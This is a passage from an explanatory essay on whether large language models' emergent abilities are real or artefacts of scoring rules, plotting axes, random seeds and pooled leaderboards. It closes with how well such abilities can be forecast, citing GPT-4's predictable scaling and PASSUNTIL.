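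They then generated more test questions and found that all the models, including the smallest, beat chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula predicts. This supports the independence assumption as an approximation for these two tasks.

The experiment is weaker as evidence that performance improves smoothly. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and four data points are too few to show whether progress between those two sizes was steady. Rogers and Luccioni complain that developers release too few model sizes to establish a jump, but the same shortage makes it equally hard to establish a smooth curve.

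The plot of the larger test can also mislead, because its logarithmic vertical axis can make a jump look like a steady climb. GPT-3's rise from 0.9 to 8.4 per cent on three-digit addition would look almost the same there as its rise from 8.4 to 80.4 per cent, although the first is a gain of 7.5 points and the second a gain of 72. A logarithmic axis is still good for showing that small models score above zero, as the researchers had predicted.

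Critics have also argued that the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis creates the appearance of a jump. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei replotted an arithmetic task on a linear horizontal axis and found that the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read.

### Measuring how sudden a curve is

To look beyond arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues re-analysed published results from BIG-bench. They needed a number for how sudden a curve is, and took a formula that BIG-bench's creators call "breakthroughness". Schaeffer and colleagues call it the *emergence score*:

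emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step).

A "step" here is the change in performance from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the model with the best result is larger than the model with the worst result, and negative if it is smaller.

Suppose four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The range is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70. The median squared step is 100, and its square root is 10, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5. Now suppose five models score 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 80 per cent. The range is 79 points, but three of the four steps are 0.2, so the emergence score is 79/0.2 = 395. An even rise would score 3 with four models and 4 with five.

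The second curve would therefore meet a threshold of 100 and the first would not, though many people would call both sudden. Percentages can differ by at most 100 points, so a curve can reach the threshold only if its typical step is one point or less, which means it must stay almost flat for most of the series and then rise sharply.

The emergence score doesn't depend on where the jump occurs. Test scores of 1, 80, 80.2, 80.4 and 80.6 per cent give an emergence score of 398, even though only the smallest model lacks the ability. A small test can also inflate the emergence score by rounding several low test scores down to zero. The typical step may then be zero, which makes the emergence score infinite.

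GPT-3's eight scores on three-digit addition give an emergence score of 321. The implied per-digit accuracies give about 25. An even rise would give 7. By this measure, changing the scoring rule removes most of the suddenness, but the curve is still far from even.

### What the BIG-bench results show

Schaeffer and colleagues found signs of emergence under at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. Because a high emergence score only suggests emergence, they also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. The listed abilities appeared under four of the 39 metrics, and two of those metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities.

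One of the two was exact match. The other, *multiple choice grade*, gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 if it doesn't. On a question with two options, if the probability of the right one rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the grade changes from 0 to 1. The overall score jumps if this happens on many questions at about the same scale, and rises gradually if it happens at different scales.

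The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are. If nine in ten BIG-bench results used them, we would expect about nine in ten emergent abilities to appear under them, whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so the absence of jumps under the others suggests that the metric makes a difference.

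"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some reported jumps may be luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten series of models, a search through all the combinations is likely to find a few curves that look sudden by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, though its figures multiply to about 88,000.

A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. Schaeffer and colleagues chose tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the *Brier score*. For a question with two possible outcomes, this score is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct outcome, so lower is better.

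But a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at choosing answers. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives its pick a probability of 90 per cent is right half the time, and its average Brier score is 0.41. If it instead gives both options 50 per cent, its score improves to 0.25 because it is no longer overconfident, even though it is no better at identifying the right one.

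Wei and colleagues had seen a related effect in three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, its loss fell on both the right and wrong answers, because the larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy began to rise. Smooth improvement in a continuous metric therefore doesn't always mean progress on the task. Measuring progress on a multiple-choice test requires checking that the right answer is becoming more likely relative to the wrong ones.

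### Creating jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no previous reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress a picture and then try to reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cut-off. With some cut-offs, larger networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct pictures.

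They did the same with networks that recognise handwriting. A family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, improved steadily at identifying single characters. When the researchers gave credit only for identifying several characters in a row without a mistake, the curve became steep. A family of convolutional networks, an older design for images, behaved the same way with sets of digits.

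These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how often this has happened with language models. Finding that out requires rescoring the models' own answers, and several of the models with reported jumps, including Gopher and PaLM, were private at the time.

### Whether partial credit measures the ability

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match might make a series of small improvements look like emergence. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because they also found sudden rises on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice and errors cannot build up over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple choice grade can produce a jump even from a single choice.

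Wei and colleagues also rescored three BIG-bench tasks using metrics that give partial credit for text resembling the right answer, including BLEU and ROUGE. Performance still rose sharply at the same point under every metric. The scoring rule could still have caused the jump, because partial credit does not always grow in proportion to the number of correct tokens. BLEU multiplies its scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four tokens, so an answer with no matching run of four scores zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE scores fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

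Loss is a better test, and some jumps still appear in it. Wei points to a large kink in the loss when models transcribe text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Du and colleagues, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), report a tipping point that remains under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures during training.

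Wei's main reply in 2023 was that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any way of doing so would be arbitrary.

Token edit distance can be an arbitrary measure of how close an answer is. If the right answer is 4000 and each digit is a token, then 3999 has four wrong tokens and 9000 has only one, so the answer that is off by 5,000 gets a better score than the one that is off by 1. A model could also reduce its edit distance by learning to get the last digit right, which requires no carrying, and still be unable to add long numbers. Researchers who train models to reason make a similar complaint about scores based on overlapping text. *SuperRL* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 7.0 when the right answer is 7.5, and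 uses exact match as its main metric for that reason.

Wei is right that exact match measures what users need to know, which is whether they can rely on a model's sums. But it is a poor guide to whether the model's performance on each token changed abruptly, which is the question Schaeffer and colleagues raise. A researcher who wants to know both has to report a per-token metric alongside exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, but they don't reject exact match, and they recommend large tests for anyone who prefers it.

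A commenter in a forum thread also titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* took the objection further, arguing that researchers can rescale a graph to make a curve look straight or a straight line look curved, so the shape alone proves nothing either way. The commenter is right about shape, which is a reason to choose the metric before looking at the results, based on what the claim is about.

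Some patterns remain under any rescaling that keeps better results above worse ones. Wei gives cases in which performance falls over several increases in model size and then rises sharply. Such rescaling can't turn the fall into a rise. Wei also cites *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Small models do worse with this method than without it, and large models do much better. Rescaling could change the size of these differences, but the method would still go from harmful to helpful as models grew.

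### Which claims the objection refutes

Schaeffer and colleagues show that a steep rise in exact match or multiple choice grade does not prove that the model's underlying performance changed abruptly. Anyone claiming such a change has to show that the rise stays steep under a metric that tracks small improvements on the task itself.

The larger tests also count against some claims that an ability is present only at scale. Even the smallest GPT-3 model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested did better than guessing at two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, so these abilities were absent only in the sense of being too unreliable to use. A model that gets 0.03 per cent of sums right is useless for arithmetic, even if accuracy rises smoothly with scale to 61 per cent.

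Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), leaves out the word "some". Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that some abilities may really appear abruptly.

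The objection also does not affect claims about training or show that anyone predicted the ability. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because the paper does not explain which metrics will show a jump or when. Whether continuous metrics make such forecasts possible is a separate question. A smooth curve also does not show what happened inside the network. The network could replace memorised sums with a general procedure for adding so gradually that no metric jumped.

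## Choosing the horizontal axis and repeating the training run

The choice of horizontal axis can affect how sudden an ability looks as much as the scoring rule does. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The ability appears gradually when the score is plotted against compute. But if a company uses the same amount of compute for every model it trains over three years, then a thousand times as much for the next one, a plot against the date shows a flat score for three years and then a 30-point gain with a single release. Both plots are correct, so anyone who claims that an ability appeared suddenly has to name the axis.

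| Horizontal axis | What each point represents | What else may differ between points |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | a finished model | the amount and quality of training data |
| Training compute | a finished model | how developers divided the compute between size and data |
| Training steps | one model at a moment in its training | the text the model has just trained on |
| Pre-training loss | a finished or half-trained model | the text used to measure the loss |
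| Share of relevant data | a finished model | how much other text the model trained on |
| Calendar time | a model that was new on that date | almost everything |

### Parameters and compute

A parameter threshold applies only to models trained in the same way. On MMLU, the 57-subject test, GPT-3 clearly beat chance with 175 billion parameters but not with 13 billion. A later model from Meta, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, outscored the larger GPT-3 despite using less training compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to more and better-filtered training text.

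Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Wei and colleagues plotted the MMLU scores of these models and smaller ones from the same two series, using several horizontal axes. In each series, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 per cent, which is chance, and the largest model did much better. Those largest models were Gopher and Chinchilla, and Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but used nearly the same amount of compute.

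Models trained with equal compute can perform differently. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that their model Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU by more than 7 percentage points. They had used the same compute more effectively by training a smaller model on more text.

### Pre-training loss

Du and colleagues proposed using pre-training loss as the horizontal axis because it reflects how much a model has learned from its text, whatever the model's size. They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

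Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saving a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on twelve tasks. For each task, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model late in training therefore did about as well as a large model early in training when their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, largely followed the same curves.

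On eight of the twelve tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. They form two pairs of similar tests, so their shared threshold is less surprising than it would be for four unrelated tests.

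The curves for these four tasks have a long flat stretch, as in a sudden appearance, but rise gradually after the threshold. The definition by loss does not require a steep rise, so an ability can meet it and still appear gradually.

All-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the bend. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave the right answer, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four options. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold but were no better than 0.75, so the models had not yet learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues scored the two mathematics tests only by exact match, so the scoring rule could still explain part of the bend there.

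A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 1 billion and α is 0.3.

| Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.70 |
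| 10 billion | 2.20 |
| 100 billion | 1.95 |
| 1 trillion | 1.83 |

An ability with a loss threshold of 2.2 would appear at 10 billion parameters. If training on more of the same text lowered L∞ to 1.5, the ability would appear at about 3.3 billion parameters, even though its loss threshold had not changed. In the table, each tenfold increase in size also lowers the loss by less than the one before, so an ability that improves steadily as loss falls will improve less with each increase.

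*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in small transformers that had to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but models of every size learned it at a loss of about 0.065. In another version of the experiment, the smallest model learned it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

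Models with equal losses can have different abilities if they trained on different text. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, took models that had trained mostly on English and trained one copy of each further on Basque text alone, and another on a mixture of Basque and 20 per cent English. They compared the copies by *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

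| Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters | Perplexity on Basque text | Accuracy on Basque tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 13.66 | 29.5% |
| After training on Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| After training on Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |

The copy trained without English was slightly better at predicting Basque but scored 7 points lower on the tests. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of the training run that included English. It never rose sharply in the other run, although the two perplexity curves looked very similar.

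To find out why, Elhady and colleagues gave the models puzzles in no particular language, such as working out from three examples that the answer is always the largest number in a list. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 45 per cent of them before this training and 43 per cent after training on the mixture. When it was trained on Basque alone, its score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20 per cent. It was losing its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which the Basque tests required, while its predictions of ordinary Basque text kept improving. Including English in only the first tenth of the training prevented most of the damage.

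This result limits Du and colleagues' claim but does not contradict it, because they compared models trained on the same body of text. They also warn that losses are not directly comparable if they were measured on different text or if the text was divided into tokens differently. Researchers who report a loss threshold therefore need to specify both the training text and the text used to measure the loss.

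### The share of relevant training data

Developers usually mix a small amount of specialised text, such as encyclopedia articles, into a much larger amount of web text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the specialised text a model remembers. They wrote 320,000 biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them with web pages. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and tested whether each could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

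For a given mixture, small models memorized almost none of the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60 per cent, and this size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the text. The share of biographies also had a threshold. A 70-million-parameter model scored near zero at shares of 25 per cent or less and improved steadily at shares above 30 per cent. In a separate test with four times as many biographies, a 410-million-parameter model scored near zero when the share was 30 per cent and about 80 per cent when it was 40 per cent.

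Longer training did not remove the threshold. With the share at 20 per cent, Gu and colleagues kept training the 70-million-parameter model until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the model's accuracy was still near zero. They tested facts by exact match, but report that the thresholds also appear in the loss, which is a continuous metric.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training puts that capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. Suppose using a certain amount of capacity to store biographies would lower the average loss by 3 units in a model of any size. Using the same capacity on web text would lower the loss by 8 units in a small model, 5 in a medium one and 2 in a large one, because larger models have already learned the most useful patterns. Only the large model gains more from biographies than from web text. If the share of biographies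 doubles, storing them would lower the loss by about 6 units, so the medium model would also gain more from biographies.

This explanation implies that a model might remember more if it trained on fewer biographies. Gu and colleagues tested this by randomly removing some biographies while keeping the biographies' total share of the training text the same. Each remaining biography then appeared more often and was worth more of the model's capacity, and the models memorised significantly more people.

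In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies alone, and the amount of knowledge the models stored grew in proportion to their size. The same ability can therefore appear gradually with size when models train only on biographies, but suddenly when they also train on web text. A claim of emergence is incomplete unless it states both the horizontal axis and what the researchers held constant.

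### Training steps within one run

An ability can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives an early example from OpenAI's first GPT model. To test whether the model could judge the sentiment of a sentence, the researchers checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "very positive" or "very negative" coming next. At some point during training, its performance on this test jumped, even though the number of parameters stayed the same.

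The standard example is *grokking*, in which a network learns its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later. Power and colleagues (2022), who named the effect, trained small transformers on problems such as division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained the network on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving the test problems before 100,000 steps, and needed almost a million to solve nearly all of them.

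Power and colleagues plotted performance on new problems against training steps, using a logarithmic axis for the steps. On a logarithmic axis from 1 step to 1 million, the interval from 100,000 to 1 million takes up only the last sixth of the plot, so the rise looks sudden. On an ordinary axis, the same interval takes up the last nine-tenths, and the rise looks more gradual. The long delay between learning the training problems and solving new ones is real on either axis, but how steep the rise looks depends partly on the choice of axis.

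Berti and colleagues cite recent evidence that grokking also happens outside such toy problems. Abramov and colleagues observed it in a transformer that answered questions by combining facts from Wikipedia, after they added artificial facts to the training data. Li and colleagues reported it in the pre-training of a language model with 7 billion parameters, where it happened at different times for different groups of training text. The average loss might therefore not show a jump on one group.

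A network can also learn a skill suddenly without any delay between training examples and new ones. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, explain how with a very simple network. It has two layers, each with a single parameter, and multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the correct multiplier is 1, and the inputs have a typical size of 1, training changes the parameters at the rates

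da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Each parameter speeds up the growth of the other. If both start small, both grow slowly at first, and then faster and faster until the product *ab* approaches 1. If the parameters start equal and their product starts at *p*, then after time *t*

ab = 1 / (1 + (1/p − 1)e^(−2t)).

The table below compares this with a one-layer network whose single parameter starts at zero and grows as 1 − e^(−t).

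| Network | Time to reach 10% of the target | Further time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two layers, product starts at 0.001 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Two layers, product starts at 0.000001 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

The rise takes the same amount of time in all three cases, but the two-layer networks seem to learn almost nothing for a while beforehand. A smaller starting value lengthens this delay, which makes the rise look more sudden.

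Skills that come up more often in training develop sooner. If the frequencies differ enough, a network will master one skill while the next still looks absent. Nam and colleagues report that a model of this kind closely matched how a small but more realistic network learned a series of artificial skills, whether they plotted the skills against training time, data or parameters. The model's equations are smooth, so a jump within a run does not require a sudden change in the data or the training procedure.

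### Repeating the run with different seeds

A curve may also jump because some training runs happen to turn out better than others. Published scaling curves usually show one run at each size, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training, at each of several sizes, hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seed.

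For one task, addition, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size on sums with up to 35 digits, then tested them on sums with 40. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with most networks either handling the longer sums well or mostly failing. They also trained 250 networks at each size to count from one number to another, and the results again fell into two clusters.

As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of networks that scored above 20 per cent and the average score of those networks rose much more gradually. Suppose, for example, that a successful run always scores 80 per cent, a failed run always scores 5 per cent, and larger models succeed more often. The most common score then jumps from 5 to 80 per cent once more than half the runs succeed, even if the success rate rises gradually.

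| Model | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 27.5% | 5% |
| Third | 50% | 42.5% | 5% and 80%, equally |
| Largest | 70% | 57.5% | 80% |

The mean score rises by 15 points at every step, but the typical run goes from 5 to 80 per cent. A researcher who trains each model once will never see a score near the mean. The four scores have a 54 per cent chance of showing a single clean jump, which could come at any of the three steps, and a 36 per cent chance of showing a larger model doing worse than a smaller one. In most of the remaining cases, every run fails and the ability seems absent at every size.

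Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in their real results. On the counting task, one seed's scores rose almost in a straight line with network size, while another's jumped. Using the same seed at every size does not solve the problem, because a seed produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes.

The scoring rule does not explain the clusters. Exact match could split similar networks into successes and failures, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously as a network improves. The addition results still formed two clusters.

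One change in these experiments was abrupt. No single-layer network could count beyond the lengths it had trained on, however wide the layer was. Highly successful runs first appeared when networks had three layers, or when each layer had two attention heads, the components that let a network relate tokens to one another. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at these sizes still failed, so a researcher who trained only one network per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

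They then tried larger models. Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they started with a trained model, Qwen2.5, with 500 million parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on different mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent the runs split into two clusters, and above 20 per cent they all scored around 25 per cent or higher. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs reached that level when only 10 per cent of the text was MMLU questions. The two clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but the loss on the training text formed a single cluster.

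A model that scored near zero on the four-option test did worse than guessing because it was not producing valid answers. A score of 25 per cent showed only that the model had learned the format. The two clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a model had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, and much less whether it knew the subjects. All the runs also started from the same pre-trained model, so the experiment cannot show how much 80 full training runs would differ.

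In a third set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead will produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the training text could favour the correct one. When 10 per cent of those sentences favoured it, some networks scored zero on the test and others scored between 80 and 100 per cent.

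The mean score in this experiment also jumped between two neighbouring mixtures, from near zero to about 80 per cent. Since individual runs scored either zero or at least 80 per cent, the share that succeeded must have risen sharply. The chance of success can therefore change abruptly on some axes, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

Random variation between training runs can also produce a curve that falls before it rises. On the counting task, the mean score fell and then recovered as Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider. The successful runs scored better as width increased, but the share of runs that succeeded fell before it rose. Wei had argued that no change of scoring rule could remove a curve of this shape. Repeating the runs would show whether the dip in such a curve comes from lower scores among successful runs or from fewer runs succeeding.

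These experiments show that a single run at each size is weak evidence for where a threshold lies. A few repeats may not be enough either. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at a given size, five runs will all fail about one time in six. The experiments do not show that luck caused any particular jump in GPT-3 or PaLM, because nobody has trained models of that size hundreds of times.

### Pooling models from different families

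Public leaderboards let researchers study many models without paying to train them. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, collected the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The models had between 10 million and 180 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they fitted a smooth curve of score against size, adjusting for architecture and type of training. They concluded that the results challenge common assumptions about emergent abilities.

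Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) later also analysed 4,569 leaderboard models and described what they found as "gradual emergent abilities". The phrase is a contradiction if "emergent" means sudden, but it makes sense under Wei and colleagues' formal definition, which also covers gradual appearance.

Pooling can hide jumps, though. Suppose three families of models each jump from 10 to 70 per cent on a test, one at 3 billion parameters, one at 10 billion and one at 30 billion. The average across the families will be 10 per cent below 3 billion parameters, then 30, then 50, and finally 70 per cent above 30 billion. It rises in even steps, although no family improves that way. Moving each family's scores up or down by a fixed amount, to allow for differences in architecture, would not line up the jumps. Fitting a smooth curve to the pooled scores then smooths out the remaining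 steps.

The mix of models on the leaderboard adds to the difficulty. In the 2024 data, 63 per cent of the models were fine-tuned and more than half had the Llama architecture, so many were probably variants of the same few originals. Only about 2 per cent had between 35 and 80 billion parameters. Pooling the models can also create a false jump if those above a certain size happen to come from developers with better training data.

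The leaderboard results are good evidence that no single size works as a threshold for language models in general. To find out whether abilities jump within a family, researchers would have to plot each family separately, using models that differ only in size.

### Calendar time

News reports usually describe progress by date. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

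A gain of about 70 points in eight months is sudden when plotted against time, but it does not show how the score changes with scale. The newer model may have had more parameters, more training compute, better data or a better training method, and the dates do not show which of these raised the score. The score could have risen steadily with compute if compute grew quickly, or risen without any increase in compute if OpenAI found a better way to train.

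The test setup also affects scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent when ARC Prize used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the change of setup alone accounted for almost 30 points. Evidence about scale would have to come from models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, all tested with the same setup.

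## Checking whether the ability could have been predicted

People often call a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 unpredictable. They may mean that nobody could have worked out the new score from the scores of smaller models, that the developers did not expect the jump, or that informed outsiders did not expect it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A score may surprise outsiders even though the company forecast it correctly from small models it never released. It may also surprise developers who could have extrapolated it from smaller models but never ran the test on them. Testing any of the claims requires settling five things before the result is known.

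| Claim | Forecaster | Information | Target | Date of forecast | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can extrapolate the score | a stated method, such as fitting a particular formula | results from smaller models, up to a stated size | a larger model's score on a named test, with a fixed prompt and scoring rule | before anyone tests the larger model | a stated margin, such as 5 points |
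| The developers did not expect it | named members of the team | everything they knew, including unpublished results | the score of the model they are training | before they see any of its results | the range to which they gave a 90 per cent chance |
| Informed outsiders did not expect it | a named panel | published papers and scores | the best public score by a given day | before the result leaks or appears | the range to which they gave a 90 per cent chance |

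The claim that nobody could have predicted an ability by extrapolation is the hardest to establish, because it covers every method, including those that nobody has invented. A failed forecast shows only that one method failed with the information it had. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a reading of Wei and colleagues' definition in which an ability is emergent only if nobody can predict its improvement by extending a scaling law. On that reading, an ability stops being emergent when someone finds a scaling law that predicts its improvement.

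### Fitting a curve and forecasting one

Suppose the answers on a test are ten tokens long, and the largest model so far has a loss of 0.4 on each token. By the exact-match formula, it gets 1.8 per cent of the answers right. A company now plans a model a thousand times larger, or three tenfold steps. The forecast for that model's score depends on how far the loss falls at each step.

| Loss after each step, as a share of the loss before it | Exact match one step ahead | Two steps ahead | Three steps ahead |
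|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 24% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 14% | 25% |

All three rows describe smooth progress. Before the new model is tested, a researcher may have no reason to prefer a ratio of 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7, and can then forecast only a score between 25 and 61 per cent. If the model scores 42 per cent, the researcher can work backwards to a ratio of 0.6, draw a curve through all the points and call the result predictable. The range for a forecast one step ahead is much narrower, from 6 to 14 per cent, so a report of a successful forecast has to state how far ahead the forecast was made as well as its error.

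Rescoring a published jump until it looks smooth is also an explanation after the event, not a forecast.

### GPT-4's predictable scaling

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind while training GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that much of the project went into developing training methods that behave predictably across scales, because adjusting such a large model by trial and error is impractical.

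One forecast was for the loss on OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. The researchers fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where *C* is training compute and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. They used only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and it was highly accurate.

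The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Here they used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. This has the same shape as the exact-match formula when the loss falls as a power of compute. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published plot shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. OpenAI reports that the others came out almost as well, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

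The target, the information and the date were all fixed in advance. But the report doesn't state how much error was allowed or how large the error on HumanEval was. The method also requires every model used in the fit to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts, so it can forecast how a weak ability will grow but not whether a missing one will appear.

OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger. Extending that trend would have predicted a low score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it.

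### Whether GPT-4 and BIG-bench are comparable

Wei used GPT-4 to argue that some abilities are far more predictable than others. He wrote that researchers could predict some of GPT-4's results from models with a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

Rogers and Luccioni object that the two cases differ in more than the ability. OpenAI knew which evaluation it would forecast and optimised its training for predictability, whereas nobody had planned the BIG-bench evaluation that way.

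Their objection is strong. OpenAI also chose which problems to include and trained its small models by the same method as the large one. In the BIG-bench cases, nobody registered a forecast that then failed. Wei and colleagues looked at a finished curve and judged that nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat stretch before it. The contrast may therefore reflect how much effort went into forecasting each result. A fair comparison would pick tasks at random before the large model is trained, then apply one forecasting method to all of them.

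Wei is still right that, in practice, a company can forecast only the abilities it thinks of testing. A forecast for programming gives no warning of an ability that nobody had in mind.

In the same 2023 post, Wei left open whether a smooth metric could be used to forecast exact match or multiple-choice scores, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Several groups have since tried to forecast these scores, with or without a smooth metric.

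### Measuring success that ordinary tests miss

One approach is to measure exact match itself more finely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called PASSUNTIL. The tester has the model answer the same question repeatedly until it gets a set number right, usually one or two, then divides that number by the number of attempts. If one correct answer is required, a model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 gets an estimated success rate of 0.005 per cent. The tester gives up after about 100,000 attempts.

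The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to each question using the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, relying partly on the loss for questions that small models never solved. They then forecast the average score of the largest model.

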